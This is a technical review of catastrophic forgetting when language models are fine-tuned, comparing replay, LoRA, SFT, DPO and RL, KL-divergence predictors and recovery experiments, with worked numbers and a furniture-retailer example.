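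The computer science result is much less certain than the other two. Mai labels the margins of error as 95% intervals, but their sizes match single standard errors, which are about half as wide. The 5-point margin on the original score fits a test of about 100 questions. If the two scores were independent, the 13-point fall would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Mai reports that the fall is significant in a paired test, which accounts for both models having answered the same questions. The GSM8K fall is over 20 standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it, but it comes from one small model and one small training set.

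Losses can also be uneven within a single benchmark. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports how SFT on LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, affected performance in each MMLU-Pro subject. Llama3-8B-Instruct's performance fell by 12.0% in engineering, 5.7% in physics, 0.9% in mathematics and 0.1% in business. The unweighted average fall across all fourteen subjects was 2.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also lost the most in engineering, at 9.8%. The Llama model's performance in history hardly changed, even though history is further from mathematics than engineering is.

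### Formulas for forgetting

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, with LoRA, forgetting rose almost linearly with how well the model fitted the new data. Forgetting also followed a power law in the number of weights trained and the number of training steps. Smooth relationships like these could let a developer predict forgetting from small experiments.

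That study measured forgetting by how far the new model's predictions had moved from the old model's, so even an improvement would count as forgetting. Its conclusion that forgetting is a consequence of fine-tuning performance needs qualifying, because in the MedCalc results, nearly equal performance on the new task came with general scores 31 points apart. The straight line it found at one learning rate may not hold at another.

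Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, added replay to the formula. They trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on general web text, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and program code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and the share of replayed web text from 0% to 5%. Each of the 1,500 runs stopped where the model did best on unseen text of the new kind. The loss on web text after fine-tuning then fitted

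$$L = L_0 + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

L₀ is the loss on web text before fine-tuning, D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of replayed data. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text.

For scientific papers from arXiv, A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. For the smallest model, with N = 41 million weights, and D = 30 million new tokens, D^β is about 175, AD^β is about 266,500 and N^α is about 430,000. The fraction AD^β/N^α is therefore 0.62, and adding E gives a loss increase of 0.68. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.44. Raised to the power α, this is about 4, which divides the fraction and reduces the loss increase to 0.22.

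| Model | Rise in loss without replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The loss is an average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A rise of 0.68 therefore means that the typical p falls to 51% of what it was. A rise of 0.22 lowers it to 80% of what it was, and a rise of 0.07 to 93%.

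In this formula, ten times as much new data doubles the fraction, because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. Ten times as many weights divides the fraction by 5.5. Luo and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite effect of model size, but the formula uses loss on web text, which has no floor set by random guessing to limit the measured decline.

Replay is also far more effective here than in the mixture model described earlier, which had no prompts to separate old behaviour from new. In one run with 1% replay, about 600,000 tokens of old text were enough. The benefit varied with the new data. B was 9,135 for mathematics exercises and 287 for Wikipedia, which resembles the web text the models had already been trained on.

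The constant E remains even with more replay or larger models. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps that let the weights settle, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate undoes some of this, even if all the data is from pretraining.

The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss. Most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, so the error is a larger percentage of the rise. When the researchers fitted the constants on models with up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, they could predict the loss of the larger models on the larger datasets to within 0.83%. Developers still can't use a rise in loss to predict how many points a model will lose on GSM8K.

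### Replay without the old data, and room to learn

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay method for developers who don't have the original training data. They sample text from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they penalise the KL divergence on that text between the token probabilities of the frozen copy and those of the model being trained.

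The first test of self-generated replay used a model with two million weights that learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do remainder arithmetic, in that order. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy on each old task collapsed as it learned the next, while self-generated replay prevented any forgetting.

For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When they gave the chat model only the marker that begins a text, it produced passages that looked like its original training data, including the start of an essay on Cinderella. The KL penalty, applied to either this text or text from another model's training data, almost eliminated the drop in the average score on MMLU and two other knowledge tests.

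The penalty mattered as much as the text. When the researchers instead used ordinary replay, training the model to predict the other model's data, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that the borrowed text was new to the model, so learning to predict it changed the model further. The penalty only discourages changes to the model's existing predictions.

Replay can't help if a model has no capacity left for anything new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained a six-million-weight model on English and Spanish text, once with 20 tokens per weight and once with 17,000. The model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English. The one trained on 17,000 was nearly at capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, however strong the penalty.

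The same study supports Lin and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting. However, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model needs to learn the new task, and below a certain rate, further cuts no longer reduce forgetting. Replay allowed a high rate with little forgetting, which made training much shorter. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used one with a billion.

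### LoRA

LoRA can make a model lose earlier abilities even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. The two-weight model from the theory shows why. Suppose the weights are frozen at (1, 0) and the trainable addition starts at (0, 0). Training on the new input moves the addition to (0, 1), and the output on the old input becomes 2, the same error as in the earlier example. Switching the addition off restores the old answer but removes the new one.

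*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies forgetting in a simplified mathematical model of a transformer. Its results suggest a fairly sharp change from remembering to forgetting as the LoRA update grows. The number of layers also matters, because a small disturbance can build up as text passes through the model.

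In practice, LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares the two using a score for general ability, where 1 is perfect. A higher rank gives LoRA more parameters to train.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain program code, 20 billion tokens | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.545 |
| Programming instructions | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
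| Plain mathematical text, 16–20 billion tokens | 0.616 (rank 256) | 0.613 |
| Mathematics instructions, 16 passes | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.559 |

After training on code, LoRA kept 7 to 10 points more than full fine-tuning, but after training on mathematics at rank 256 it kept almost nothing extra. LoRA forgot less at lower ranks. Under both methods, forgetting increased with longer training and was mildest when the training data was plain mathematical text, which is mostly English sentences.

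LoRA also learned less than full fine-tuning, so it may have forgotten less only because the model changed less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tests this by comparing models that fit the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, but at high learning rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning, and the paper describes its advantage as "not a guarantee".

Other experiments have found no advantage for LoRA. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. In Lin and colleagues' MedCalc test of Qwen3-4B, LoRA at the low learning rate scored only 19.5% on the medical task, against 54.8% for full fine-tuning, and its general score was also 2 points lower. At the high rate, LoRA's general score was 21 points higher than full fine-tuning's, but its medical score was only 23.7%. LoRA usually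 needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so running both at the same rate puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

In that test, Gemma's general score after LoRA was 12.41% at both learning rates, although its medical scores differed by 16 points. This looks like an error, because two separate training runs are unlikely to cause the same amount of forgetting to two decimal places. The model may have stopped giving answers that the graders could read, or the paper may repeat a number by mistake.

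Some researchers try to improve LoRA by limiting where or how it changes the model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a curvature penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation, which preserved about 4 points more of the old ability than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty preserved more but slowed learning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT changes the last layers of a model most. When they applied LoRA only to the middle layers of OLMo2-7B, it scored 37.5% on GSM8K, versus 28% with LoRA on every layer. They attribute forgetting to the last layers, but the higher GSM8K score could also come from better learning.

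### Why published losses differ so much

Part of the spread comes from how the loss is calculated. BLOOMZ 7.1B's MMLU score fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, a loss of 7.5 points, or 23% of the original score. Luo and colleagues' measure gives 18% because it averages the losses after each of the five tasks, and the early losses were smaller. Guessing would score 25%, and the model lost more than 90% of its margin above that.

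The choice of benchmark also limits how large a measured loss can be. BLOOMZ could fall only 8 points on MMLU before reaching the score expected from random guessing. The three benchmarks in the MedCalc experiment all require written answers that a program checks, and a model that stops producing checkable answers can fall from 78% to almost 0%.

The remaining differences come from the training. Using a low learning rate, stopping early and replaying some general data may result in no measurable loss on benchmarks. Several passes over specialised answers at a high learning rate may lower scores by 30 points, close to the 33-point average that Tang and colleagues found in their 19 pairs of models. Published experiments are not a random sample of these choices, because researchers who want to test a remedy need a model that forgets, and a high learning rate reliably produces one.

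### Larger models and company data

The evidence here on model size comes from models with at most about eight billion weights, and the formula with replay is based on models with 1.27 billion or fewer. For a model with 100 billion weights fine-tuned on the same 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.062, nearly all of it from the constant E. That would be good news for developers of large models, but it extrapolates to a model about 80 times larger than any that Bethune and colleagues trained.

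It also assumes that large models have spare capacity. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per weight. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that such models forget more than their size alone would imply. Neither study tested a large model with that much pretraining.

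The datasets are tidier than a company's would be. MedCalc contains one kind of question with checked answers, while the furniture retailer's 20,000 conversations mix refunds, delivery dates and complaints, and some of the replies will be wrong. The retailer may also fine-tune again next quarter, starting from this quarter's model. Luo and colleagues did train on several tasks in sequence, but in only one order.

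The retailer also can't look up its own constants in the forgetting formula. Across the twelve kinds of text, none of which was customer service, A ranged from 2.4 to 1,523 and B from 263 to 9,135. To fit new values, the retailer would have to fine-tune models of several sizes and measure their loss on the original pretraining data, which it doesn't have. It can more easily fine-tune its chosen model at two or three learning rates and compare the benchmark scores, provided it keeps separate questions for the release test.

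## Supervised, preference and reinforcement training compared by experiment

Supervisors at the furniture retailer already accept or reject draft replies, so the retailer could also use their judgements for preference tuning or RL instead of training its model to copy past conversations. Researchers have compared these methods by training a copy of the same model with each one and running the same benchmarks on every copy.

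### The alignment tax and the KL penalty

OpenAI built InstructGPT (2022) from GPT-3 in three stages. It fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers the second rated higher. The training made the model worse on some public language benchmarks, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax".

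OpenAI's remedy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, was a form of replay. During RL, the model also practised predicting text from its original training data. With a KL penalty included, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d}[\log \pi(d)]$$

where r is the predicted preference score, π_ref is the model before RL, and d is a passage of the original data. The constants λ and γ set how much the two added terms count. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Yong Lin and colleagues found a similar loss in a small open model. They got the best balance by averaging the model's weights from before and after RL.

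The KL penalty discourages answers that the model was unlikely to give before training. For each answer the model samples, the program subtracts from the reward λ times the log of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an answer's probability has risen from 2% to 20%. The ratio is 10 and its natural log is 2.3, so the program subtracts 0.23. For an answer that has gone from 10% to 20%, it subtracts only 0.07.

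The program applies this penalty only to answers to the training prompts. If the retailer trains on refund requests, the penalty limits how much the refund replies change and protects chemistry answers only indirectly.

### How DPO can make good answers less likely

DPO needs neither the second model nor newly sampled answers. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, it minimises

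$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, it behaves like this:

| Preferred answer's probability | Rejected answer's probability | Loss |
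|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.69 |
| Doubles | Unchanged | 0.66 |
| Halves | Falls to a hundredth | 0.52 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the good answer has become half as likely. In practice, training often makes both answers less likely, and the rejected one more so. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair. A retailer's model could learn to avoid a rude refund reply and become more likely to write replies that no supervisor has assessed.

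*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is not well known. One remedy adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, so the total loss rises if that answer becomes less likely. A developer can't predict from the formula alone how much general ability a model will lose under DPO. Thede and colleagues measured this loss in a matched comparison with SFT.

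### RL and SFT at equal skill

A model that learns little of a new task often forgets little too, so a fair comparison needs models that perform equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. The new task was mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools, and the average score on the six benchmarks from HellaSwag to HumanEval measured how well the model kept its prior abilities. For each method, they selected the runs within two points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve through them.

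The SFT copies learned mathematics from correct solutions by DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, and chemistry from correct answers by GPT-4o. The RL copies received the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The RL copies' benchmark average hardly changed as they improved at the new task. The SFT copies lost general ability as they improved, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

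Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether SFT had changed only the format of the answers by comparing the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured how much paragraphs that are close together in one model are also close in the other, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement with the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, so SFT had changed more than the format.

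Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They measured the average loss on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives losses in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

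| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On IFEval, RL improved performance less than SFT did, which may account for part of its smaller loss on other tasks. That can't explain the Countdown results, where RL produced a far larger gain than SFT and caused no measurable loss. In a chat test, the original Llama model's replies beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After training on Countdown, they won 42.0% of the time with RL and 0.0% with SFT, which suggests that the SFT model no longer held ordinary conversations.

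The SFT learning rates probably exaggerate the gap in forgetting between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried no rate below 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT of language models, while Lin and colleagues found far less forgetting on medical calculations at 1 × 10⁻⁶. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ for their smaller models. This reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short on the new task even after more passes through the data. Neither Shenfeld's study nor Chen's compares RL with SFT of a language model at 1 × 10⁻⁶.

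### On-policy answers or wrong answers

Two differences from SFT could explain RL's smaller losses. In RL, the model trains on its own current answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. GRPO, the RL method in both studies, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. In the version Shenfeld and colleagues used, an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

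To separate the two features, they trained models on the chemistry task with four objectives:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own current answers** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Answers from other models** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a weight of 0. SimPO, like DPO, compares answers in pairs, but it has no frozen reference model. 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO's results were similar to SFT's. Forgetting therefore depended much more on the source of the answers than on whether the method learned from wrong ones.

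Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison to the group average, often learned less but forgot almost as little as those trained with GRPO. The KL penalty also made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

The SimPO result suggests that preference tuning on stored pairs can cause forgetting, since the rejected answers did not protect the model from it. The result comes from one task and one small model, and it is weaker evidence about DPO, which uses a reference model to limit how far the model moves during training.

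### A law of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They propose

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

which is the average divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on prompts from the new task. To estimate it, a developer has the original model answer some of those prompts. A program takes the log-probability of each answer under the original model, subtracts the log-probability under the fine-tuned one, and averages the results. The estimate needs no benchmark and no old training data.

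Testing such a law takes hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small image network. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the same image had several correct answers. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. They used about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method.

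A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). RL and SFT fell on the same curve, as did SFT with two different sets of labels. Other quantities did worse:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π), the proposed law | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀), the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight changes, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
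| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Total size of the weight changes | 0.34 |

The low figures for weight changes fit the two-weight model, in which the harmless change was larger than the harmful one. KL divergence in the opposite direction did almost as well as in the proposed direction, so the toy task gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy, but real differences between runs could also produce it. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a large change on new prompts should damage old abilities.

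### The nearest correct solution

If KL divergence governs forgetting, RL must find solutions with low divergence. The digit task shows how this could happen. Suppose that, for an image of a four, the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each of the five odd labels 2%. If RL removes the odd labels and keeps the even ones in their old proportions, each even label ends at 20%, and the divergence KL(π‖π₀) is log(0.20/0.18), or 0.1. SFT on labels that call every even digit "0" pushes that label to 100%. Both networks always get parity right, but the SFT network's divergence is log(1/0.18), or 1.7.

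Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the correct answers in their original proportions gives the error-free distribution nearest to the original model's. They then treat RL as repeatedly selecting the model's current correct answers and adjusting the model to match them. Under the theorem, this process converges to the error-free model with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those the network can represent.

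The proof assumes a finite set of answers, rewards of 0 or 1, and an error-free solution that the network can reach. Adjustments must be exact, or their errors must add up to a finite total. The possible models must also form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally don't belong to this class.

In practice, RL takes small gradient steps instead of fully matching the correct answers each time. In Cheng and colleagues' model of strategies, taking such steps without a KL penalty keeps only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, which is not the solution nearest the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their theorem can at best approximate what happened in their experiments.

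Two experiments also tested the idea directly. In the digit task, "oracle" SFT, which used the calculated nearest error-free labels, forgot less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that SFT causes forgetting through the answers it trains on, and that better-chosen answers would avoid it.

Chen and colleagues found that training language models on answers close to their own output did not prevent heavy forgetting. Their method, Self-SFT, samples answers from the starting model and discards the wrong ones. The remaining answers are a sample from the nearest error-free distribution, at least for prompts the model sometimes gets right. Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on a larger model's answers and 0.3 after RL. The models made two passes over at most five answers per prompt,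 so they may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they were sampled from.

Iterative-SFT reduces forgetting by having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, then training on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen models trained this way matched or beat the accuracy of SFT with little or no forgetting. The method takes less compute than RL, which samples new answers at every step.

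### Where KL divergence fails to predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues also measured KL(π₀‖π) on new-task prompts for 18 of their models. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. Some of the individual results are hard to reconcile with a single curve:

| Model and training | KL divergence | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
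| Llama 1B, RL on MMLU | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on IFEval | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, RL on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The problem is partly that divergence differs in scale between tasks. SFT produced divergences of about 850 to 1,250 on Countdown and 9 to 48 on MMLU, perhaps because the estimate accumulates over longer answers. Recalculating the correlation separately for each task from the published values gives 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

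These higher figures come from six models per task and mostly reflect the gap between RL, which had low divergence and little forgetting, and the two kinds of SFT. A developer doesn't need to measure divergence to know which models it trained with RL. Between SFT and Self-SFT on the same model and task, the method with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case in which RL kept more old ability than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method and compared the models' "circuits", the sets of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that determine their answers. To find these heads, they replaced the heads' activity with activity from an altered question and checked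 whether the answer changed. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model's included about 52%.

This evidence against the law is weaker than it first appears. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas the law uses KL divergence on the new task. Their RL model also started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT with SFT followed by RL. Because they mapped the circuit with chemistry questions, the overlap doesn't directly measure the parts the model uses to follow instructions or write code. They report neither the size of the KL divergences nor the benchmark scores.

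Training on documents provides a clearer counterexample. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught chat models new facts from 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents. On the biomedical documents, a larger KL divergence often went with less forgetting, though each correlation used only six data points.

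### When on-policy data is not enough

Padmanabhan and colleagues also had models rewrite the documents in their own words, then trained the models on the rewritten versions. This makes the text closer to what the model would write, but the models still lost about as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and programming as they did with the original wording. Adding a KL penalty didn't help either.

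The researchers' own method, DiSC, did reduce forgetting with training text taken directly from the documents, so on-policy data is not the only way to limit forgetting. A frozen copy of the model takes the start of a document as input and predicts the next sentence token by token. The model in training receives only that sentence and learns to match the copy's probabilities, so it has to absorb information from the earlier text. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and over 25 on mathematics, while DiSC lowered each by less than 5.

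In the same study, the benchmark scores that had risen most when the developer turned the raw model into a chat model also fell most after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Scores for general knowledge and some kinds of reasoning hardly changed, so a gate with only knowledge tests could miss most of the damage.

Conversely, models can train on their own answers and still forget a great deal. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a teacher gives probabilities for the next token at each step. The teacher is a copy of the same model that is also given a solution or feedback. The model learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which guide it in far more detail than a single reward would.

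Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO by training models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category. When the SDPO teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third task.

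After training on a single task, SDPO's largest losses came on benchmarks at an intermediate distance from the training data, such as graduate-level science questions after mathematics training. Evron and colleagues found the same pattern in linear models, where losses were largest when tasks overlapped to an intermediate degree.

Wang and colleagues explain the extra forgetting with a theorem about KL divergence. For a given success rate, let Q be the solution nearest to the original model P₀, and let P be the solution that the teacher leads to. Their result amounts to

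$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

In the digit example, labelling every even digit "0" had a divergence of 1.7, of which 0.1 came from giving up wrong labels and 1.6 from preferring one correct label to the others. A teacher that can see a solution may likewise favour its wording and method, even when many other answers are equally good. The theorem shows that the model moves further than it needs to, but the prediction that it will forget more as a result still depends on the law.

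On-policy data alone also failed to prevent forgetting in robot-control models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that these models could learn tasks one after another with little forgetting when training combined RL, LoRA and a large pretrained model. Removing any one of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back.

### Correct answers in someone else's style

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study why training on another model's correct answers can do harm. They use a linear model that chooses between two answers and can phrase each in several ways. For example, "4" and "four" are two phrasings of the correct answer to 2 + 2. The SFT teacher is always right but prefers some phrasings, while the RL reward ignores phrasing.

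A preference for one phrasing can change the model's answer. Suppose the model assigns 60% of its probability to the right answer, split evenly over six phrasings at 10% each, and 40% to the wrong answer, including 25% on a single phrasing. If the program always picks the most probable phrasing, it outputs the wrong answer, even though the right answer has a higher total probability.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause errors of this kind on an old task the model had mastered, while RL causes none. The proof requires a model with no initial preference among phrasings and a teacher whose preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. The new task's inputs must also be off-centre, so that the learned preferences don't cancel out on average. In simulations with eight tasks, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teacher had no preferences or the inputs were centred,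 but only when each training step averaged over a very large sample. With small samples, SFT still made more errors than RL.

The forgetting in this model is also temporary. If SFT continues long enough in small steps, the errors on both tasks shrink to zero, because the old and new tasks share an underlying rule. Chemistry and refund policy don't share such a rule, and Liang and colleagues didn't train any language models. Their result is a possible explanation for why correct answers can do harm, but it can't show how much of the loss in the larger experiments comes from style.

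### Choosing a method and using KL divergence as a warning

RL on tasks with checkable answers has usually reduced general ability less than SFT on another model's answers has. The main reason seems to be that RL trains on fresh answers from the current model, since SFT did nearly as well when it used them too. The advantage is not guaranteed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics lowered one Qwen model's tool-calling score by eight points. The direct comparisons are limited to models with at most 14 billion weights, and mostly use tasks that a program can mark.

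No program can grade a reply to an angry customer. The retailer could train a second model to predict its supervisors' judgements and use those predictions as the reward, but InstructGPT was trained this way and still lost general ability. Iterative-SFT may suit the retailer better. The current model would draft replies, supervisors would accept some, and the retailer would fine-tune the model on those before collecting new drafts. This would take more of the supervisors' time, and no one has tested the method on this kind of work.

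Estimating KL divergence takes little compute, and Chen and colleagues used only 100 prompts per task. The retailer could compute it for each candidate before running any benchmarks, but could not take a safe limit from the published results. A limit low enough to reject the Qwen model with a divergence of 3.0, which lost 14 points, would also have rejected the Llama model with a divergence of 70.6, which lost none. The retailer also couldn't tell from the divergence which ability had declined.

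Divergence is more useful for comparing candidates trained from the same model on the same prompts. If one candidate has ten times the divergence of the last few, the retailer has good reason to test it first and more thoroughly, but a low divergence doesn't justify skipping the benchmarks.

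## Recovery experiments on whether a lost ability is erased

A benchmark can show that a fine-tuned model has stopped answering some questions correctly, but not why. Fine-tuning may have erased the ability from the weights, or the model may still have the ability but no longer apply it when a user asks in the usual way. For example, the nutrition model that answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value probably still had some knowledge of greetings.

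To find out whether a lost ability is erased or just inaccessible, researchers intervene on the fine-tuned model and test it again. Suppose a model has learned the birthplaces of 1,000 people, and after fine-tuning on something else it gets nearly all of them wrong. A researcher retrains it briefly on 50 of the birthplaces and tests it on the other 950. If it now gets most of those right, the knowledge must have survived, because the 50 examples don't contain those answers.

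Restoring a lost ability is evidence that it wasn't erased, provided the intervention doesn't supply the answers. New learning is harder to rule out for skills than for facts, since 50 worked sums could teach some arithmetic to a model that never knew any. A researcher can check for this by giving the same 50 sums to such a model. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong intervention.

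### Prompts, web text and a few old examples

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, changed the prompt but not the weights. They suspected that a model infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Their method, conjugate prompting, makes a question look less like the fine-tuning data while requiring the same ability. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, they translated the prompts into other languages, and some of the lost abilities came back.

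This is the cleanest kind of recovery experiment because the weights stay the same and translating a question adds no information about the answer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites it as evidence that a model can perform worse without having lost knowledge.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, used further training instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models for ten passes over general instruction data, then trained copies from different stages on ordinary web text, using as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data. They called the earlier loss "pseudo forgetting" if a copy returned to the original model's scores on MMLU and ARC, another multiple-choice test, and "actual forgetting" if it didn't.

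The 7-billion-weight model showed pseudo forgetting for about four passes and actual forgetting after that. In the 13-billion-weight model, actual forgetting began after two passes. The changes were small, since the smaller model's charted MMLU scores all lie between about 41% and 47%.

These results are harder to interpret because the web text resembled Llama 2's original training data, so it could have refreshed old knowledge, as replay does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing passages the model could already predict well. Even so, some copies scored higher than the original model, which recovery alone can't explain. The label "actual forgetting" also overstates the evidence, because a longer or different intervention might have restored the later copies too.

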